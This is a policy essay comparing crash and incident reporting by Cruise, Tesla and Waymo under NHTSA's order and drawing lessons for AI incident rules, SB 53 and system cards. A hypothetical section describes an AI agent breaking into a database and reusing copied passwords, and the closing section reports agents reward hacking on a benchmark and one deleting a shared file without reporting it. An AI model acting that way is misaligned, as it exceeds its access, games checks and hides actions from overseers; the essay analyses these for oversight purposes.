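Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's staff set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. The firm's best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

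Some Cruise staff knew that regulators had missed the dragging. After the DMV meeting, according to Luu's notes, the deputy general counsel wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Less than two and a half hours later, Cruise filed a report that left out the dragging. Others recalled a colleague saying they had been lucky that the DMV did not ask. Quinn Emanuel answered that relief after a meeting does not prove a plan to deceive beforehand. That is a fair defence of the meeting but a weak defence of the written report that followed.

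Ten months after the review came out, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the federal investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge does not quite refute Quinn Emanuel, which had found the evidence insufficient "to date". It concerned the written record, and intent to influence an investigation is broader than intent to conceal a fact. Companies also accept such agreements to avoid a trial, and no court tested the evidence. Still, it would be unwise to treat the January review as clearing Cruise.

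A company's own review can establish much about who knew what and when. Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It published messages that embarrassed its client and that few outsiders could have obtained without legal powers.

The gaps in Quinn Emanuel's report were mostly where Cruise or GM had an interest. The firm did not interview any regulators, although the central dispute was about what regulators had seen. Some witnesses who had been laid off would not talk. The firm never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that night. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that GM was also a client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Cruise also heavily redacted Exponent's technical analysis before publishing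 it, removing even the number of cameras on the car.

State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist reported. Federal investigators obtained privileged documents and witnesses, but much of what the public knows about decisions inside Cruise comes from a firm that Cruise and GM were paying. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for commissioning and publishing a thorough review. Such credit is a sensible incentive, as long as officials use the review as evidence and still do their own investigation.

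### Three ways to fail to report

A company can fail to report an incident, report it late, or report it accurately but leave out something important. Cruise did the last two, and a rule that treats all three as the same offence will handle at least one of them badly.

Failing to report an incident should carry the largest penalty because it is the hardest failure to catch. A regulator that receives no report has to learn of the incident some other way, such as from customers, employees or the press, so a reporting rule also needs to protect whistleblowers. Of the four incidents in NHTSA's October 2023 investigation of Cruise, two had come to light only on social media. In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to tell NHTSA about a safety defect, a faulty switch, and had misled consumers about it. GM had by then acknowledged 15 deaths. In its agreement with the Department of Justice, it had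 to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor.

A daily fine suits late reporting, since the harm grows with time and the delay is easy to measure. The CPUC fined Cruise by the day, although Cruise had telephoned the commission the day after the crash. In effect, the commission treated an incomplete account as a late one. That was a convenient way to calculate the fine, but $7,500 a day was unlikely to change Cruise's usual practice of answering data requests on the last permitted day.

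A report that omits the worst fact can do more harm than no report at all, because the regulator has a document on file and may stop asking questions. NHTSA could tell that Cruise had left out the dragging only because it had the video. Cruise later reviewed its past reports and added details to four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so the incomplete reporting was not limited to this crash.

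A company can violate the CPUC's rule against misleading the commission even unintentionally, by leaving out facts essential to the commission's understanding. This is a good rule for incomplete reports, because intent is hard to prove even with 205,000 documents. Intent could still increase the penalty.

### What an AI incident report should require

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's database during a test. Its developer reports the break-in truthfully but does not mention that the agent copied passwords and kept using them for two days. This failure would be much like Cruise's, and several requirements would make it less likely.

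The form should ask specific questions about what happened after the first event. Cruise's staff had a box asking for "post-crash details" and still misread it. An AI form could ask when the agent took its last unauthorised action, what access it kept, whether copies were still running and how staff stopped them. A developer could answer "not yet known", but would have to say when it expected to know. Officials would notice a blank field more easily than a missing sentence in a narrative.

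Developers also need a duty to correct earlier reports. Cruise already had one, because NHTSA required an update after ten days and further updates when a company learned something materially new. The duty failed because Cruise left it to someone who hadn't heard the new information. The duty should apply as soon as anyone responsible for the incident learns the fact, and the person filing the update should have to ask the engineers directly. A correction should also go to everyone who received the mistaken version, including reporters. Cruise's first press statement was an honest mistake, but Cruise kept repeating it after 6:45 a.m., when it knew the statement was wrong.

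Raw records let an official check the developer's account. A developer should preserve the agent's logs, the instructions it received, the actions it took and the exact model version, and give the regulator a copy. Showing the records on a shared screen is not enough, because it can lead to disputes like the unresolved one over the DMV meeting. The regulator would often have to keep the logs confidential, since they may contain customers' private data.

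Handing over records cannot replace a written explanation. Cruise's staff planned to show the video without explaining it, and NHTSA had the full video 57 minutes before it received the incomplete report. An AI developer could similarly hand over thousands of pages of agent logs with the two important lines somewhere in the middle, so the developer has to point them out.

Finally, a named person should answer for the report's accuracy. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report. For AI, the engineer's signature seems more important, provided that the engineer has seen the logs. The signer should also confirm having asked the people who handled the incident what the report leaves out. Otherwise a company can give the job to an honest employee who knows very little about the incident, as Cruise did.

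### Whether penalties make companies write less

Lawyers may respond to heavy penalties by cutting every report to the minimum, since each extra sentence could be wrong or could help someone suing the company. The first report about an AI incident will often contain mistakes, because staff may need weeks to understand what an agent did. A developer that fears being punished for them might delay its report until it is certain, or keep the report vague.

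This is a strong objection to penalties for early mistakes, but Cruise's case gives it little support. The company wrote too little before anyone had fined it, and its messages show that it feared headlines. Courthouse News noted that prosecutors also cited Cruise's cooperation and internal investigation as reasons for the mild outcome. A rule can offer similar leniency in advance by waiving penalties for errors that a developer corrects promptly, while heavily penalizing the omission of known facts. Specific questions also help, because a lawyer can shorten a narrative more easily than avoid a yes-or-no answer.

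The objection is partly right. Even a perfect report would have harmed Cruise, since the dragging exposed a defect that led to a recall. No reporting penalty can remove a company's reason to hide news that could close its business. A regulator can only make hiding it riskier than reporting it, and fines of $2.1 million may not have been enough.

The Cruise case supports requiring AI developers to report everything they know about an incident, including what happened after the first event, and to correct the report as soon as they learn more. This rule depends on the regulator having the raw records and enough skilled staff to compare them with the written account.

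## Tesla's redacted crash reports and the Washington Post lawsuit

NHTSA can read Tesla's crash reports in full, but the public cannot see Tesla's description of what happened. Cruise, by contrast, misled NHTSA by leaving the worst part of a crash out of its report. Both companies filed under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 to learn quickly about crashes involving driver assistance and automated driving. In 2024 the *Washington Post* sued the agency to obtain the parts of the reports it withholds.

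### How the Standing General Order works

Only companies that NHTSA names in the order and formally serves with it have to report. They numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about continuing the reports for another three years. Drivers have no duty to report anything. For a company on the list, the process runs like this:

1. The company receives notice of a crash on a public road in the United States. A signal from the car counts as notice, and so does a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story. The company must act on an allegation even if it has not verified it.
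2. It checks whether its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. NHTSA uses this window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. Without it, a system that switched itself off a second before impact would never appear in the reports.
3. It reports within five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car had an automated driving system, a crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow also qualifies.
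4. It reports less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month, but only for automated driving systems. The crash must have damaged property. In addition, the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, or the company's car must have been the only vehicle involved or have hit another vehicle or object.
5. It corrects earlier reports by the same monthly date if it learns something materially new about the injuries, the status of the system, the account of the crash or certain other fields.

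On the form, the company reports the vehicle's identification number, whether the system was on, how the company heard about the crash, the worst injury, the damage, the car's movement just before impact, what data is available, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. The company also writes a narrative of the crash. NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month, without personal details or anything the company claims as confidential business information.

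### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 renewal

NHTSA amended the order in 2025, effective that June. The agency dropped the one-day deadline that had applied to Cruise for reporting serious crashes. Companies no longer have to file a form for months when they had no crashes, repeat what another company has already reported, or update a report on a fixed schedule when they have nothing to add. NHTSA also removed fields it did not consider critical to safety and stopped collecting reports of most minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated car.

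NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million in staff time. It expects 9,574 submissions a year at two hours each, with an hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. The cost averages about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects to have on its list. Much of the reporting the agency cut was repetitive, so fewer hours do not necessarily mean worse information.

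Most of the fourteen comments on renewing the order supported it but proposed changes, and NHTSA made none of them. It declined to collect data on near misses or total mileage because it regards the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. It also refused to require outside verification, which it thought would delay the reports and add to their cost. Instead, its staff check the reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it could reconsider these choices in the process.

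One remaining weakness is that a company has to report only the crashes it hears about. Consumer Reports (2026), in its comment on the renewal, described two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that collection to detect crashes. It learned of one crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after it happened. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, contacted the company.

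Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report crashes. That seems right, because under the current definition a carmaker that collects less data has less to report. Tesla therefore files many reports partly because it knows more about its cars.

### Three fields that a company can withhold

In the order, NHTSA tells companies that it "will not keep this information confidential" and will publish it, with a few exceptions. Consumer Reports identifies three fields that a company may claim as confidential business information:

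- the version of the driver assistance or automated driving system
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which the company designed the system
- the narrative

Tesla has withheld the narrative on 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have withheld almost none, according to a count in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, last updated in October 2026. Tesla also redacts the other two fields on nearly every report. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's secrecy, but it worked from public files, so anyone can repeat the count.

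By the same count, Tesla accounts for about 85% of driver assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Its choice to redact the narratives therefore keeps roughly 85% of them from the public. Electrek accepts that Tesla's cars probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, so the share is little evidence of whether they are more dangerous.

Other carmakers also ask NHTSA to keep records confidential, but usually different kinds of records. In a defect investigation, Honda sought confidential treatment for material such as design changes, warranty claims and its own assessment of the alleged defect. These records show how a company builds and repairs its cars, whereas a crash narrative mostly describes an event on a public road, often in front of witnesses.

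NHTSA worked mainly from Tesla's narratives when it investigated Autopilot. It analysed 510 crashes that Tesla had reported between August 2022 and August 2023, and it had videos and data logs for only some of them. Outsiders could not repeat that analysis from the published files.

### One redacted report and one full account

Electrek matches redacted reports to local news stories by city, month, vehicle and time of day. It matched one report to a crash in Clute, Texas, where a Model 3 ran off the road into a pool in a public park, killing a 23-year-old man. The police thought he might have fallen ill. Tesla's report to NHTSA shows that driver assistance was on and the car was travelling at 104 mph.

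A police file on a fatal crash in Washington State contains much more information. NPR (2025) obtained material from the state patrol through a public records request, including the findings of a detective who had examined data from the car.

| Question | Clute, from Tesla's published report | Washington State, from the police file |
|---|---|---|
| Was driver assistance on? | Yes | Yes, for about the last two minutes |
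| Which product was it? | Not public | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| How fast was the car going? | 104 mph | Low speed |
| Were the driver's hands on the wheel? | Not public | The car had not detected them for more than a minute |
| What was the driver doing? | Not public | Distracted by his phone, by his own account |

The Clute report raises a question about driver assistance that the public accounts had missed, but it doesn't include enough information to answer it. A system can be on within 30 seconds of a crash without causing it. Because the car was going 104 mph, the obvious question is whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, and a narrative of the crash might answer that.

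The answer could help Tesla. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Electrek accuses Tesla of releasing details that favour its software and withholding the rest. Whether or not that is fair, readers who see only the favourable cases cannot tell how typical they are.

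The redactions' larger harm is that they keep researchers from comparing crashes. One police file can show how long one driver's hands were off the wheel, but with thousands of narratives and version numbers, researchers could study how often this happens and whether it became rarer after Tesla changed its warnings. Collecting police files one at a time is a poor substitute. Even a complete file may contain only Tesla's interpretation of its raw data, and Electrek asks the police which of the two they received.

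The unredacted fields are still useful. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and found it in the next monthly release. Tesla may have filed the report on its normal schedule, but nobody could have noticed the gap if NHTSA had published only annual totals.

### Reports that arrived months late

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting because many reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. At the time, companies had to report a serious crash within one or five days of learning of it. In a September letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA attached more than 120 report numbers and asked Tesla when it first learned of each crash and why it took so long to report it.

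Tesla had listed "Other: Internal Data Process Review" as how it learned of some crashes, and NHTSA asked what that meant. It also asked for a list of system failures since August 2021 and for information about faulty parts that might have kept cars from sending data. Technical faults could explain many of the delays, and late reports of crashes that Tesla found by checking its own records are better than none. NHTSA had a more serious question because it had received allegations of crashes on Autopilot or FSD that customers had described in claims to Tesla but that Tesla may never have reported.

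NHTSA reissued the request on 10 October. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated 21 November, Tesla asked the agency to keep material in its first response secret. In October 2026, more than a year after the audit began, Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation. NHTSA had cited public access to safety information in its September letter as one reason the reports mattered.

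### What the judge decided

The *Post* sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in May 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records unless an exemption applies (Law360, *WP Company LLC v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2024). Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* quoted the newspaper's complaint that NHTSA "withholds critical details about the technologies in use" and about where and how crashes happen. Tesla joined NHTSA in arguing for secrecy.

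A federal judge in Washington ruled on 25 March 2026. The exemption at issue for Tesla's three fields, known as Exemption 4, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. To use it, an agency has to clear several hurdles:

1. The agency bears the burden of proof, and judges read exemptions narrowly. *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026), a decision from the same court in the same week, restates this general rule.
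2. The information must be confidential. The judge looked at whether the particular company customarily keeps it private, not at what the rest of the industry does. Government assurances of secrecy also count.
3. Since 2016, the agency must also show that release would foreseeably cause harm. For commercial information, this means genuine harm to the company's business that would discourage others from giving the government similar information.

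Tesla won on the version and narrative fields. Its own evidence filled gaps in what NHTSA had submitted, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The *Post* argued that Tesla drivers can already see individual data points in an app or on the car's screen, but the judge held that the same information could still be confidential when Tesla gave it to the government in aggregate. Disclosing the two fields would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

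NHTSA had not yet justified withholding the field on operating conditions, because the judge found a genuine factual dispute over the last requirement, that release would harm Tesla. This field records whether the car was inside the conditions Tesla designed the system for, which tells a competitor much less than a description of how the software behaved. Treating the fields differently therefore seems sensible, though a version number also reveals little to a rival unless it is combined with the narratives.

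NHTSA also lost on redactions to other manufacturers' reports. The manufacturers' requests for confidentiality, and NHTSA's decisions to grant them, were evidence of how the manufacturers treated the information but were not enough on their own to justify the redactions. NHTSA had withheld crash locations for privacy. The judge thought that privacy interest "barely greater than de minimis" but wanted more information before weighing it against the public interest. Under the Exemption 4 test for Tesla's narratives, once a company shows that they are confidential and that release would harm it, the court does not consider the public's interest in how people died.

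NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for secrecy, with few exceptions, and the judge held that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on this. That reasoning could matter well beyond Tesla, because an agency that keeps agreeing to secrecy can make later disclosure harder to defend. Tesla has continued to ask for secrecy. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covered data on 22 reported crashes in December, and a further request in March covered eight.

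The judge granted only partial judgment, so the *Post* would ordinarily have to wait for a final ruling on the remaining fields before appealing over the narratives. In October, Electrek reported that Tesla was still redacting nearly all of the narratives.

Earlier litigation over NHTSA's crash data went the other way. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not withhold its early-warning data, which carmakers file to help it spot defects (Automotive Fleet, *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public*, 2008). That ruling took years of litigation, so even a newspaper that wins may receive old information about cars whose software has since changed many times.

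### The case for trade secrets

Tesla's best argument is that, although a competitor could learn little from one narrative, several thousand, each tied to a software version, would show which situations each version failed to handle and which update fixed the problem. Competitors would normally have to spend a lot of money to learn this, and Tesla told the court that publication would let them "read ahead", according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. Ford or Honda would lose far less by publishing because each has far fewer reports.

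Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), the March letter about eight crashes, adds that the material would reveal which data points its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. Some narratives will also be wrong, because NHTSA wants reports within days and based on unverified allegations, and a newspaper could publish an early mistake as a company's admission. Lawyers who expected this would shorten every narrative, and NHTSA would lose detail that it has used in a major investigation.

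These are good reasons to protect some of the material, but they are less persuasive for withholding a whole narrative, because much of what makes it useful to a rival also makes it useful for safety. If a competitor learns from Tesla's reports that a system mishandles a certain type of junction, it can fix its own cars before someone dies. Tesla bears the burden of that lesson while other companies share the benefit, so unsurprisingly Tesla won't volunteer the information. This is a reason for the law to require disclosure from every company equally.

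Thin narratives are also less of a concern under a compulsory order than under a voluntary scheme, because a company cannot refuse to report and NHTSA can send a formal information request if a narrative is too short. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have published their narratives for years. These may well be brief, but a brief public account of a fatal crash is more useful to people outside the agency than a detailed secret one.

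### California's sealed incident reports

Under SB 53, California keeps more from the public than NHTSA does. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. What counts as a critical safety incident is a separate dispute. The required form has only four items:

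- the date
- the reasons the incident qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a model

The developer "may" amend the report if it learns more, but carmakers must correct theirs. The deadline also has the same flaw as NHTSA's definition of notice, because a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents to report.

SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The exemption covers every field, including the date, so a newspaper in the *Post*'s position could not make the state show that releasing a particular field would cause harm. Similarly, the harm test that Congress added to FOIA in 2016 does not apply to Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute makes secret. If Congress copied California's clause into a federal AI law, reporters could lose the argument that kept Tesla's operating-conditions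 field in dispute.

The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information in place of the reports, starting 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering similar risks.

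Secrecy is easier to justify for AI incidents than for car crashes, because an account of how a model got around its safeguards could help an attacker, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. That justifies sealing the technical account at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, but it does not justify permanently hiding which company had an incident or when it happened.

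Anonymous totals also work badly when few companies report. NHTSA receives thousands of reports from 106 companies, so its totals can show a trend, but SB 53 applies to a handful of large developers. If the summary records three incidents, readers will not know whether three companies had one each or one company had three. Enough detail to make the summary useful may also let readers guess the company, and officials who worry about that will tend to cut it. A reporter could not match an official record to an event in the news, as Electrek does, because the record would have no company, model or month.

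### Fields that no company can seal

The Standing General Order has worked best where NHTSA decided what would be published before any company filed. Although Tesla strongly prefers secrecy, readers can still see that driver assistance was on in the Clute crash and how fast the car was going. The redacted fields are the ones NHTSA let companies claim as confidential. Public access to them came to depend on each company's habits, NHTSA's habit of agreeing to the claims and a lawsuit that has lasted more than two years. The legal test even favours a company that has always kept its information private.

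A rule for AI could therefore specify in advance which fields of an incident report are public. These might include the developer, the model and version, the dates of the incident and its discovery, whether the model was in internal use, the type of harm, and whether the developer has contained the problem. The fields should describe what happened without explaining how to repeat it. The developer could send a longer technical account to the regulator alone, with a fixed date for reviewing whether it still needs to be confidential.

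Even with fixed fields, a company can fill in every box and tell readers very little, as Tesla's "Other: Internal Data Process Review" shows. The form should offer specific choices wherever possible, and a developer that picks "other" should have to publicly explain why in a sentence.

Tesla's case supports requiring AI incident reports to include a fixed set of public fields, listed in law or regulation, that no developer can claim as confidential. Lawmakers would need to settle the list before officials promise secrecy, because companies can come to rely on such promises and courts may protect that reliance. California has already promised secrecy in SB 53, so its legislature would have to amend the law to make these fields public in future reports.

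## Waymo's published safety figures and what outsiders can check

Waymo files crash reports under the same NHTSA order as Tesla, but it uses them to promote its service. On its safety website, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It claims the cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

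### Where the 82% comes from

Anyone can rebuild the percentage from the rates on the site:

1. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which makes about 183 crashes over 271.3 million miles. A crash counts if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was to blame.
2. The human comparison rate is 3.77 per million miles, or about 1,024 crashes over the same distance.
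3. Waymo therefore had 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%.

The human rate involves the most judgement. Waymo divides the number of police-recorded crashes on surface streets in its cities by the miles people drove there. It then raises the rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Finally, it gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since denser areas have more crashes.

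### How far the percentage moves

| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, as published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any injury, without the increase for unreported crashes | 0.67 | about 2.56 | about 74% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury, San Francisco only | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
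| Any injury, Los Angeles only | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is the most impressive figure and the least precise, since it compares about three Waymo crashes with an expected 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough to estimate one.

San Francisco affects Waymo's overall result more than any other city. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without it, the overall reduction in crashes falls from 82% to about 73%, which is still large but shows how much the average depends on where Waymo operates.

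Which human drivers Waymo is compared with seems to matter less, at least when the groups differ only in how new their cars are. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Nobody has a good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's published rate, they would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate.

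The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total.

### The insurers' recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. Waymo lists IIHS among its research partners, but the institute used NHTSA's files and a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked like this:

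1. They took NHTSA's reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving. That left 736.
3. They read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, had the car carried no costly sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.
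4. They divided the 64 by Waymo's roughly 50 million miles and compared the result with police records from the same urban areas.

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. The method counted every "maybe" as a yes, which worked against Waymo, so it does not seem to favor the company.

IIHS's 81% reduction is very close to Waymo's 82%, but the underlying rates are quite different. IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both well under half of Waymo's own figures. It left out Waymo's trivial crashes, and it neither added unreported human crashes nor gave extra weight to dense streets. Either pair of rates is defensible, but comparing a rate from one pair with a rate from the other is not. Waymo's figure of 0.67 for its own cars against IIHS's 1.49 for human drivers would give a reduction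 of 55%, and IIHS's 0.28 for Waymo against Waymo's 3.77 for human drivers would give 93%.

IIHS president David Harkey accepted in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Teoh and his co-authors caution that their result does not cover other companies or cities that Waymo has yet to enter, and that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a car "safe".

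They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, which lowers Waymo's injury rate because there was no occupant to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good answer, but it does not show how large the effect on injuries is.

### Which inputs an outsider can check

The crash count is the easiest part to check. Waymo publishes the NHTSA report number and category of every crash it counts, and adds dates and locations that NHTSA's public file has sometimes lacked. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious recent crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, not the driving software. Waymo also obtains police reports through public records requests, and these provide a second source for serious injuries.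 Outsiders can also check the crash rate for human drivers, because it comes from state crash records and public mileage estimates.

The mileage figures come only from Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report them, and NHTSA declined to add that requirement when it renewed its order. But only a very large error would reverse the finding. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%.

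Waymo's published figures are weaker on driving conditions. IIHS found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo may drive worse at night or just drive more then, and outsiders can't tell which without its mileage by time of day. Waymo's figures also come from cities with hardly any snow, and their comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, not freeways.

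Remote help is even harder to assess. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance, and the company says an independent audit found that it follows industry practice. Its downloadable data cover miles, crashes and comparison rates but not how often the cars ask for help. NHTSA's reports don't show this either. In them, Cruise recorded a remote operator or assistant in its driverless crashes while Waymo recorded none, although both companies used remote staff.

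A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no collision. Blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the reported data. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the figures incomplete.

IIHS had its own list of what was missing from the federal system:

- miles from every company, by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving kept apart
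- one main record for each crash
- whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact
- the injury scale that police already use
- limits on redaction, including a ban on blacking out a whole narrative

The institute could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because it did not have their mileage. Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it supports a standard reporting system that includes airbag deployments and an injury scale.

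### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also publishes crash figures for its driver assistance. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a national average of one for every 702,000 miles. On the face of it, Autopilot was nine times safer, but the two numbers differ in several ways besides the software:

- Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The national average covers every kind of road.
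- Autopilot is driver assistance, so the figure measures the software and its human supervisor together.
- Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car.
- Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, as it did in the lopsided comparison it gave European regulators.

Comparing a fleet's airbag crashes with human drivers' crashes of every severity can make the fleet look much safer than it is. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, and IIHS counted 4.06 police-reported crashes of all kinds. A fleet that was only as safe as the average human driver would look about 60% safer if its airbag crashes were compared with that total.

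Tesla also gave a rate for its own cars without Autopilot, one crash for every 993,000 miles. Comparing Autopilot with that rate accounts for the age of the cars but not for the roads they were driven on. Outsiders cannot make the adjustments themselves, because the institute's method requires reading crash narratives and Tesla withholds nearly all of its own.

### Selective publication

Selective publication means publishing true figures chosen by the party they favour. Every figure can be accurate, unlike Cruise's false report that there were "no updates". Selective publication also differs from withholding, such as Tesla's redacted narratives, because readers get some figures and may not realise that others would change their view.

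Waymo has done a mild version of this. In June 2025 it stopped showing its comparison of police-reported crashes on its website, and that September it announced the end of its comparison for crashes with any property damage. Waymo (2025) publicly explained that California's police records miss many minor crashes, and that NHTSA's amended order had changed which minor crashes a company must report, so no figure for human drivers was comparable any longer. Both reasons are sound, and the police-reported results stayed in the downloads. Still, the measures left on the page were more favorable to Waymo. The recount by IIHS suggests that a police-reported figure would be nearer 68% than 82%.

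Waymo publishes the same headline measures on a regular schedule, which limits its room to choose what to report and would make a bad quarter hard to hide. In June, Waymo (2026) covered 220 million miles and again reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

The larger problem is that Waymo volunteers its mileage and other robotaxi companies do not, so the public mostly sees the record of a company that has a good one. Even if every company were honest, the published evidence would make driverless cars in general look better than they are. Requiring the same figures from every company would fix this, but asking Waymo for more detail would not.

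### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with a table of strong benchmark scores but no model card (Google's term for a system card). A short card followed about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish a report with each significant new model.

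The scores were presumably accurate, but people choosing a model in those three weeks could read how capable it was but not how it had done on tests for dangerous abilities. Google's defence also depended on what counts as a release, and members of the public were already using the model.

California's SB 53 now deals with most of this. Developers must publish a report by the time they make a new frontier model available to others, and the largest must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer probably couldn't avoid the requirement by calling a model experimental, although the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models send a safety report to the European Commission before a model goes on the market, but the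 public may see at most a summary.

These rules make it harder for a developer to leave out the system card. The 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex reflects that change, since OpenAI had published a card and its critics argued about the safeguards and reasoning it described. But the rules don't specify which tests a card must include, so a developer can still run twenty tests of its own design and give the most detail on the ones that went well.

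### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests that developers do not design. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a task's checks instead of doing the work. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

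*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

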